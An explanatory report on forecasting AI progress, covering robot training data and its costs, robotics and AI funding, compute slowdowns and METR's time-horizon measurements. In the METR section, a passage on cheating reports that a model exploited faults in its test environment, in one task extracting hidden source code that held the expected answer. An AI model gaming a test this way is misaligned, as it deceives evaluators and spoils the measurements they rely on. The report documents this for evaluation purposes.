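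Teleoperation comes closest to the data a robot needs, because it records camera images and exact joint positions from the same kind of robot that will later use them. But each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Chen reports in *Take Ten-Thousand* that early equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan per set and that operators suffered fatigue and joint pain from the slow, repetitive motions. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches. According to Generalist AI, this lack of force feedback, together with delays and poor visibility, makes teleoperated movements slower and less fluid. China nevertheless had about 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025.

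Handheld and wearable grippers let people record training data without a robot. A person does the task with a pair of pincers fitted with cameras and sensors, which record how the pincers move. Xiaomi collected 100,000 hours this way and about 7,200 hours with its own robots, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Labelling that much material by hand would have been impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into equal pieces and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. The recordings do not show how a particular robot's arm has to bend to follow the same path, so Xiaomi used about 10,000 further hours, mostly from robots, to teach its model that. Generalist AI calls its own wearable devices low-cost but gives no price. It first said its data came from devices and robots, and later said it had pre-trained both GEN-0 and its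 successor, GEN-1, without any robot data.

People can record first-person (egocentric) video with only a head-mounted camera. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes Micro1, a company that receives more than 160,000 hours of this video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. The camera does not measure the position of each finger or the force of a grip, so developers have to estimate the movements from the images or add tracking equipment.

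Raw footage costs very little per hour, but usable footage costs more because much of what workers record is unusable. The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* reports that a worker in Jakarta who records five to six hours a day can earn up to about 187 dollars a month. Over 22 working days, that is roughly 1.50 dollars an hour. A robotics executive in Singapore told the newspaper that an hour of raw footage may contain five usable minutes or less. At five minutes, the cost would rise to nearly 19 dollars per usable hour. The founder of another data company told Yang that about half of its footage was usable, so the increase could be much smaller.

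Preparing footage for training can cost more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that capturing an hour costs about 100 yuan and preparing it costs 500 to 700 yuan. At that price, preparing a million hours would cost 500 to 700 million yuan. Automatic labelling like Xiaomi's should reduce the cost of preparation. These figures are weak evidence of actual costs because they come from a single anonymous source.

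Simulation records everything, including forces, and an extra hour of data takes only computing time. OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand practised in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years. Construction Physics explains that simulation works well for walking, because engineers can describe the physics well enough, but badly for handling objects, especially soft ones. Developers often vary friction and other properties at random, hoping the real values fall within the range. Combining simulated and real data also helps. Nvidia's *R²D²* reports that policies trained on both did 38 percent better on average than policies trained on real data alone, even with 400 real demonstrations.

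Developers can generate training data with a video model instead of a simulator. In Nvidia's DreamGen method, they first adapt the video model to a robot using a small number of real demonstrations. The model then generates videos of the robot doing new tasks, another network infers the robot's movements, and developers train a policy on the videos and inferred movements. Nvidia says it used this method to develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, compared with nearly three months for manual collection. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells the chips, and the comparison leaves out the recordings used to train the video model. VentureBeat reports that a related Nvidia model, DreamDojo, was trained on 44,000 hours of human video. A generated video can also show a convincing grasp that would fail on a real object.

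Robots already at work produce data as a by-product. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, collected 22 years (about 190,000 hours) of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. Nearly all of that data is parcel handling. More varied data would have to come from general-purpose robots, which aren't yet good enough to deploy in large numbers. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

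### The largest robot datasets

The largest collections for robots have grown from thousands of hours to about a million in two years. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) describes the early ones: Open X-Embodiment, which pooled over 60 datasets from different institutions, and the private collection behind π0. The later figures come mostly from the companies that own the data. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* covers the fast growth of the start-up Build AI, whose *Egocentric-100K* shows factory work. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a video collection about as large as Build AI's latest. O’Shei (2026) describes Nvidia's collection in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

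| Dataset, or model trained on it | Date | Hours | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | October 2023 | Counted in attempts, over 1 million | Robot recordings |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | October 2024 | Over 10,000 | Robot recordings |
| GEN-0 (Generalist AI) | November 2025 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices |
| Egocentric-100K (Build AI) | December 2025 | 100,405 | First-person video |
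| GEN-1 (Generalist AI) | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |
| Egocentric-1M (Build AI) | April 2026 | About 1 million | First-person video |
| DYNA-2 (Dyna Robotics) | August 2026 | Over 1 million | First-person video |
| Human-1M (Nvidia) | November 2026 | 1 million, of which 100,000 released | First-person video with hand and head tracking |

A single growth rate for this table would be misleading. Hours of data rose 27-fold in the 13 months between π0 and GEN-0, mainly because GEN-0's developers had stopped relying on robots to collect it. Published collections of robot data show no comparable rise. Xiaomi's 7,200 hours are fewer than Physical Intelligence had in 2024, and the largest open robot dataset, ABC-130K, had 3,500 hours in September 2026, according to Understanding AI. Companies may have larger collections they have not announced.

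Generalist AI's two reported totals roughly match its stated rate of data collection. In November 2025, the company reported 270,000 hours of data and said it was adding over 10,000 a week, at an accelerating rate. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) dates the GEN-1 announcement to 2 April 2026, about 21.7 weeks later. At 10,000 hours a week, the total would have reached 487,000 by then. Reaching 500,000 takes about 10,600 a week, so the stated rate accounts for the rise with very little acceleration. The true total may be higher, since the company gave 500,000 only as a lower bound. Its August 2026 report on the next model, GEN-1.5, gives no new figure.

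If the company kept to 10,600 hours a week after April 2026, it would add about 550,000 hours every year, which is linear growth. Its half a million hours would double in about 11 months, but the next doubling would take 22 months. To grow exponentially, the company would have to hire more people and ship more devices each year. Premise 1 therefore depends directly on funding for robot data, as it never did for text.

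Announced totals also need some care. For example, LightwheelAI's *EgoSuite-Open100K* lists planned hours and warns users not to double-count recordings that come in two file formats.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

The most quoted argument that robots will have to wait for data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, a robot dataset as large as the model's training data would take 100,000 years to build.

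Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion from words to hours but doesn't explain it. Ordinary assumptions give a similar answer. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is 11.7 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 780 million hours, or about 89,000 years.

The conversion treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot movement, and the size of the gap depends heavily on this choice. An hour of reading covers 20,000 tokens. An hour of π0's data contains about 90,000 recorded moments, or some 72 million tokens at the 800 tokens per moment assumed earlier. At that rate, π0's 10,000 hours contain 0.7 trillion tokens, and Llama's dataset is only about 22 times as large. Counting tokens overstates the amount of robot data, because successive camera images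 are nearly identical. But reading time is no better justified as a unit, and the two methods give estimates of the gap that differ by a factor of several thousand.

Goldberg's waiting time also assumes a constant rate of collection. His 100,000 years is 877 million hours, about 1,750 times Generalist AI's total in April 2026. At 10,600 hours a week, closing the gap would take roughly 1,600 years. It would take 11 years if the total doubled every year, and five if it kept growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year, as it did between GEN-0 and GEN-1. All three estimates count wearable recordings as robot data, which Goldberg might not accept, since he asks for video combined with a robot's motion commands.

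Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and sees the gap as a reason to change how data is collected. He proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs and collect data while they work. His main example is Ambi's machines, which gives him a commercial interest in the argument. The machines also illustrate a difficulty with the proposal, because 22 years of sorting parcels produces little data about laundry. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January 2026, returns to the same shortage, especially of data on dexterous work.

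One argument is that robots need much less data than language models. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts at ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its parameters. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training steps, it reached 83 percent. A customer would therefore need much less data to teach a robot one more short task. The results are weaker evidence about the total data needed, because GEN-1.5 had been pre-training for over eight months on the company's growing collection. Generalist AI had already claimed in 2025 that robotics is "no longer limited by data", while a manager at Micro1 told Yang that robots probably need billions of hours, and each claim suits the business of the company making it.

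Existing video is another possible source of training data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but he doubts that software can recover finger movements from it precisely enough. Recent results come mostly from video that people recorded specifically to train robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video with labelled hand movements and found that prediction error fell steadily with more data. This error correlated strongly with performance on real robots. The method still needed a training stage that used matched human and robot recordings.

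Dyna Robotics tested a much wider range. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the company trained the same model on four amounts of human video, added robot data and scored it on 14 tasks.

| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

More video helped at every step, but not by much. If the scores are treated as success rates, failures fell from 80 to 47 percent while the data grew a thousandfold. That gives an exponent of about 0.08, and halving the failures would take about 8,000 times as much video. On the same curve, reaching Dyna's stated aim of 10 million hours would raise the score by only about eight points. The exponent for Xiaomi's gripper recordings was 0.30. The two companies tested different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a forecaster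 should not add hours of video to hours of gripper recordings as if they were equivalent.

Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), an open project, points to a similar weakness outside familiar conditions. It describes a model pre-trained on 50,000 hours of human video and then adapted to a robot. In a simulated test, the model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts in tidy scenes like those it had trained on, but in only 69 percent when the scenes varied at random.

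### Touch and force

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argues that no amount of video will be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors and that a video of a hand records nothing they detect. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match, although she could see it as well as before. Goldberg shares much of this concern on The Investor's Podcast (*TECH010*, 2025).

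Video doesn't record force, so a hand holding a glass firmly can look the same as one about to let it slip. O'Shei makes the same point about Nvidia's dataset, which tracks the head and hands but not the forces on them. A robot trained on it would learn where to put its fingers but would need another source to learn how hard to press.

Brooks's objection applies less to wearable grippers. The wearer feels the object through the pincers and adjusts to it, so the recorded movements partly reflect touch even if no sensor measures the force. A teleoperator without force feedback has to guess the force, and the recorded movements reflect those guesses.

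Recent results count against the strongest form of the objection. According to Topic Queue, DYNA-2 failed completely at turning the key of a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time when trained on a million. Dyna Robotics also says that 13 minutes of task data were enough for a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap. Both tasks depend on contact, and many people would have expected them to need touch data. But these are a company's own results on selected tasks, and the robot recordings used in the last stage of training may have supplied some of what the video lacked. GEN-1.5 can open jars and zips, but it uses other sensor readings as well as video, so its success is weaker evidence about what video alone can teach.

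A better test would train the same policy with and without touch readings, on objects that break or slip when the grip is slightly wrong. If touch made a large difference in this test, the million-hour video collections would do little to help train robots that wash glasses or help a frail person out of bed. Developers would have to record much of that data again with touch sensors, which few of them now use.

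## Funding as a cause of progress and as evidence of it

Robot recordings and chips both cost money, so the growth of data and compute in premise 1 depends on the growth of funding. Some forecasters treat funding as a cause of progress, because it pays for chips, recordings and engineers. Others treat it as evidence of progress, because they think investors would not commit so much money unless they expected success. The second use is much weaker than the first, which is sound within limits because anyone can work out roughly what a sum will buy.

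### What a billion dollars buys

The Business Times' figures for first-person video came to as much as 19 dollars per usable hour, at which price a billion dollars buys about 53 million hours. The anonymous expert estimated that capturing and preparing an hour costs 600 to 800 yuan. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, a billion dollars would then buy 9 to 12 million hours. Even 9 million hours is 18 times the 500,000 hours that Generalist AI reported in April 2026.

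The 877 million hours in Goldberg's data gap would cost 75 to 100 billion dollars at 600 to 800 yuan an hour. No robotics company has that much, but it is at most a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates the AI industry now invests in a year. Finding enough people would be harder than raising the money. If each person recorded 1,500 hours a year, the job would take about 585,000 people a year. Many of the recordings would probably be near-duplicates.

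The price of renting a chip gives a rough estimate of how much training compute a sum of money buys. An H100 running at 35 percent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, a billion dollars buys 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is slightly more than Grok 4's training compute and 450 times that of the largest robot model of 2025 in Epoch AI's study.

At the same prices, money matters differently for robots because recording data costs far more than training on it once. One training pass through all of π0's recordings would cost about 22,000 dollars in rented chips, while recording a comparable amount, 10,000 hours, would cost about a million dollars at the expert's price. A robotics company that runs short of money will therefore probably have to cut data collection before it cuts training.

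The effect of the money on performance is much harder to estimate. If Dyna Robotics' curve for human video continued, spending a billion dollars to go from a million hours to 53 million would raise the average score from 53 to about 65 percent. That estimate extrapolates 50 times beyond the tested range.

### Why investment is weak evidence

Investors watch one another, so ten investments in a company can be no stronger evidence of its prospects than two. Suppose a company is as likely to succeed as to fail, and each of ten investors has a 70 percent chance of judging it correctly. If all ten decide independently to invest, the odds of success are (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If only the first two decide independently and the rest follow them, the odds are (0.7 / 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 percent. An outsider sees ten investments in both cases. Economists call the second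 case an information cascade. The followers add no information, though each may be acting sensibly, because two favourable opinions outweigh one private doubt.

Humanoids are a likely example. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a forecast that investment in them would cool. Instead, the humanoid maker Figure raised more than a billion dollars in September 2025 at a valuation of 39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The analysts concluded that they had given too much weight to whether customers wanted the product and too little to "narrative gravity". Investors had become willing to fund the years between a demonstration and a working business. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Figure had shipped about 150 robots in total. It was valued above FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, which had annual revenue of about 5.5 billion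 dollars.

Investors can value a company highly without thinking it is likely to succeed. If a successful Figure would be worth $1 trillion (a hypothetical number), then $39 billion is a fair price for about a 4 percent chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting. The valuation also doesn't show when investors expect success. An investor who expects useful household robots in 2029 and one who expects them in 2036 might both join the same round.

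Forecasters who cite both scaling curves and investment also risk counting the same evidence twice. As Activant Capital explains, Figure's valuation makes sense only if robot intelligence can scale as language models did (premise 2). If investors bought shares because they had extrapolated the scaling curves, their investment adds no evidence beyond the curves.

Investors sometimes see contracts and test results that outsiders can't, so their decisions are some evidence of progress. Sales to customers are better evidence, because a customer who finds that the product doesn't work can stop paying the next month.

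### Revenue and compute for language models

Funding for language models increasingly comes from paying customers. A more capable model attracts more of them, and investors and lenders finance data centres because they see this revenue and expect it to grow. The developer then uses the new chips to serve users and train the next model.

Anthropic's accounts show this loop most clearly, because the company had to publish them before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 16.3 billion dollars, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 2.33 to 8.95 billion dollars. Anthropic spent two dollars on these for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents a year later. The number of organisations paying it at least 100,000 dollars a year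 grew from fewer than 1,000 to nearly 12,000.

In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, of close to a billion dollars, in the second quarter, then returned to an operating loss in the third, on revenue of 17 billion dollars. These figures imply that total costs rose by about two thirds in three months, while revenue rose by 47 percent.

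OpenAI's figures are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats a press report, also based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. If both figures are right, OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue, and investors covered the difference.

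| Item, 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue, April to June | $11.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, revenue, July to September | $17 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, operating loss, July to September | $0.57 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, January to June | $8.95 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, revenue, July to September | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
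| OpenAI, operating loss, July to September | $10.9 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Press report |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the table is a poor guide to which is larger. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, dropped from about 70 to 50 billion dollars, partly because of a change in accounting. A correction of that size would move the date at which a forecaster expects revenue to reach a given level by less than four months, if the forecaster assumes that revenue triples every year. A change in the growth rate would matter more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that one quarter came in nearly 20 percent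 below the company's own plan and that revenue did not grow in the two months to the end of November, though two months are too short to establish a new trend.

Most of the data centres belong to larger companies, and some of their money circulates within the industry. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. If a cloud company invests 10 billion dollars in a developer that spends 8 billion of it on the company's servers, the cloud company records 8 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. Such sales can make demand for data centres look stronger than it is. Anthropic's revenue from thousands of businesses is better evidence of demand, even if some of those businesses are also spending investors' money.

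### Investment in robotics companies

The most useful yearly series comes from the venture capital firm F-Prime, which took companies from the PitchBook database that had raised at least 3 million dollars in total and sorted them individually by use (*State of Robotics 2025*, 2025). The series covers the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not China. The totals below, in billions of dollars, are from the firm's *State of Robotics* (2026).

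| Year | All robotics | Humanoids and general robot models | Self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 2022 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 2023 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 19.9 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 20.4 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

The growth rates in this table depend heavily on the starting year. Investment in robotics as a whole grew by only 2 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, but by 55 percent a year from 2023. Investment in humanoids and general models grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2021 and 4.5 a year from 2023. Total investment was about as high in 2025 as in 2021 because money for general-purpose robots had replaced money for cars. In 2025, about two thirds of the total came from 29 rounds of more than 150 million dollars each, while early and mid-stage rounds had been flat for five years.

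Investment rose again in 2026. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that general-purpose robotics attracted about 21 billion dollars in the first eight months, compared with 9 billion in all of 2025, according to *Кінець шоу з гуманоїдами* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian financial site Minfin. At that monthly rate, the year's total would be 3.5 times that of 2025. Robotics start-ups of every kind raised 9.9 billion dollars in the third quarter, up from 4.3 billion a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase cited in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (2026).

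Forecasters should measure funding growth within a single dataset, because estimates for the same year differ widely. Robotics funding in 2025 was 15 billion dollars according to Crunchbase and 20.4 billion according to F-Prime. The quarterly figures in PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics Physical AI VC Trends* add up to 27.6 billion, and Keay (2026), in *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, counts about 35 billion. The investor Prosus Ventures (2026) expects 89 billion for 2026. Comparing that with Crunchbase's figure for 2025 would show nearly sixfold growth, but much of it could come from different definitions of a robotics company.

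Crunchbase's list of the largest rounds also shows that the category is broad. vc.ru's *Глобальные инвестиции в стартапы из сферы робототехники* (2026) reproduces the list in Russian. The table adds Figure's round and two November rounds that Minfin reports.

| Company | Date | Raised | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Humanoids |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | One model for many kinds of robot |
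| Apptronik | February 2026 | $520 million | Humanoids |
| Saronic | March 2026 | $1.75 billion | Uncrewed boats for defence |
| Neura Robotics | June 2026 | $1.4 billion | AI for training robots in real settings |
| Shihang Intelligent (China) | June 2026 | $1 billion | Marine robots and drones |
| Agile Robots | November 2026 | $500 million | Robots already at work in industry |
| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | Robot AI at an early commercial stage |

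The largest round paid for boats, which will contribute little to a robot that clears tables.

Few of these companies publish their revenue. The only humanoid maker among the publicly traded Chinese companies that F-Prime lists had revenue of $210 million in its latest twelve months, up 12 percent. Its market value was $8.2 billion, and its loss before interest, tax and depreciation was 67 percent of revenue. Other companies report orders instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, reports that Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders. The parts supplier Schaeffler has about 400 million euros in orders from humanoid makers, but Minfin stresses that this is not revenue, because it depends on what those makers build. Revenue now pays for much of Anthropic's compute, but it has hardly begun to pay for the development of general-purpose robots, which therefore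 depends on investors' willingness to wait for returns.

### Self-driving cars after the mid-2010s

Self-driving cars show what can happen when investors lose patience. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, and Ford promised a billion dollars to Argo AI in 2017, when neither start-up had a product it could sell widely. Argo closed in 2022, and General Motors later abandoned its robotaxi programme.

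In F-Prime's data, investment in self-driving vehicles fell by 77 percent between 2021 and 2023. It rebounded to 8.4 billion dollars in 2024, but 5.6 billion of that went to Waymo. In 2025, investment fell to between 0.9 and 1.3 billion, depending on the F-Prime chart, as companies spent what they had already raised. In early 2026, Waymo raised money at a valuation of 126 billion, which took the sector's total for the year to 16 billion. F-Prime describes Waymo as the only company in the West with meaningful deployments.

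Funding misled forecasters in both directions. The 2021 peak made many companies look close to success when most were not. The 2023 low made the technology look like a failure shortly before Waymo showed that it could work. Funding also contributed to progress. Waymo could continue through the low because its parent company, Alphabet, had profits from other businesses. A robotics start-up without such a parent may have to stop collecting data just as its models begin to improve.

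If investment in humanoids and general robot models fell by the same 77 percent, it would drop from 6.1 to 1.4 billion dollars, still more than four times the 2023 level. Development would slow but probably not stop. A forecast that extrapolated the 2023–2025 growth would be wrong by years.

### How long spending can keep growing

For language models, the immediate question is how long spending on compute can keep rising about fourfold a year, as it has at Anthropic. The company's bill for the first half of 2026 corresponds to about 18 billion dollars a year. At fourfold annual growth, it would reach a trillion dollars a year in 2.9 years by the threshold formula, about as much as the whole industry now invests. Anthropic's share sale could raise as much as 100 billion dollars. That would pay for more than five years of compute at a constant 18 billion a year, but only about a year and a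 half if spending kept quadrupling each year and no revenue helped cover it.

Revenue would therefore have to provide most of the funding. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would multiply by 4.7 in a year, enough to keep pace. But growth had slowed from more than 140 percent the quarter before, and another such slowdown would leave revenue well behind.

Outside finance is available, though investors have become more cautious. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in technology shares, higher borrowing costs and doubts about whether data centres will earn back their cost quickly. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of learning some of its financial details. Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX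 had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. Epoch AI may well be right that finance will not be the first limit on compute, but companies that once paid for data centres out of profits now need money from outside investors.

### What slower compute growth would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI progress. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by a model at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this measure for software tasks and found that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

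Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In the second, researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and experiments also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore reduces progress twice, directly through smaller training runs and indirectly through fewer experiments. If the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, and the company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the result is

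future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the slope on a logarithmic scale. If compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows much as before until about 2028 and then slows. A model that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend.

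A slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the progress towards them falls after it begins. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due in 2027 on the old trend still arrives on time, one due at the start of 2029 slips by a year, and one due at the start of 2032 slips by four. Buyers who need high reliability would therefore wait longest.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied compute but kept nearly the same methods. A common slope explained 91 percent of the variation in horizons that remained after accounting for differences between models and tests. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. When they allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the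 delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

The most important assumption is that compute limits research more than people do. If AI systems could do much of the research, and better ideas could replace experiments, algorithms might improve quickly even with few new chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility, so their dates would no longer apply if it happened. When the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent, instead of 50.

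METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect. Limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and companies would make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. The paper also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would bring a one-month horizon sooner.

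## From test scores to reliable work

The time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues used to measure the effect of slower compute growth are also the most direct evidence on premise 3, that performance on tests turns into reliable work. Language models' time horizons have grown quickly for years, but the usual figures describe tasks that a model completes only half the time. Robots have reached much higher success rates on a few short tasks, though hardly anyone has measured them the same way for long.

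### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses expert estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

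The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures. An analysis of the method by METR (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

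Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.87. The model would then succeed on about 88 percent of one-hour tasks, and its 80 percent horizon would be 2 hours. A fivefold difference between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is typical, according to the first version of METR's paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

A 10-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works on it. The model usually finishes much faster. The people METR timed were new to the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

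### The series and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
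| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected a calculation mistake. This lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours.

The doubling time is 196 days if the series starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Five doublings, or a 32-fold rise, would take 2.7 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.2 years at the fastest. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old task set, it was 109 days from 2024, so changing the tasks shortened it by about 20 days.

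The task set has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. A few results can therefore change a leading model's horizon a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of them. When METR instead counted all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved its results, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit odd failures on easy tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with this task set.

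Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

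Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the January estimates for the periods from 2023 onwards and from 2024 onwards. Both figures are second-hand, but they suggest the trend continued past the old ceiling.

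### Whether progress has accelerated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on one set of tasks by combining results from many benchmarks, including ones run on only some models. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the observed scores. A model that does well on a hard benchmark therefore ranks above one that does equally well on an easy one.

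The scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0. A forecaster can measure the speed of progress in points per year, but a ten-point gain does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, starting in October 2024. But analysts who search past data for a bend will often find one, so a better test is whether a curve with a bend predicts results they did not use to fit it.

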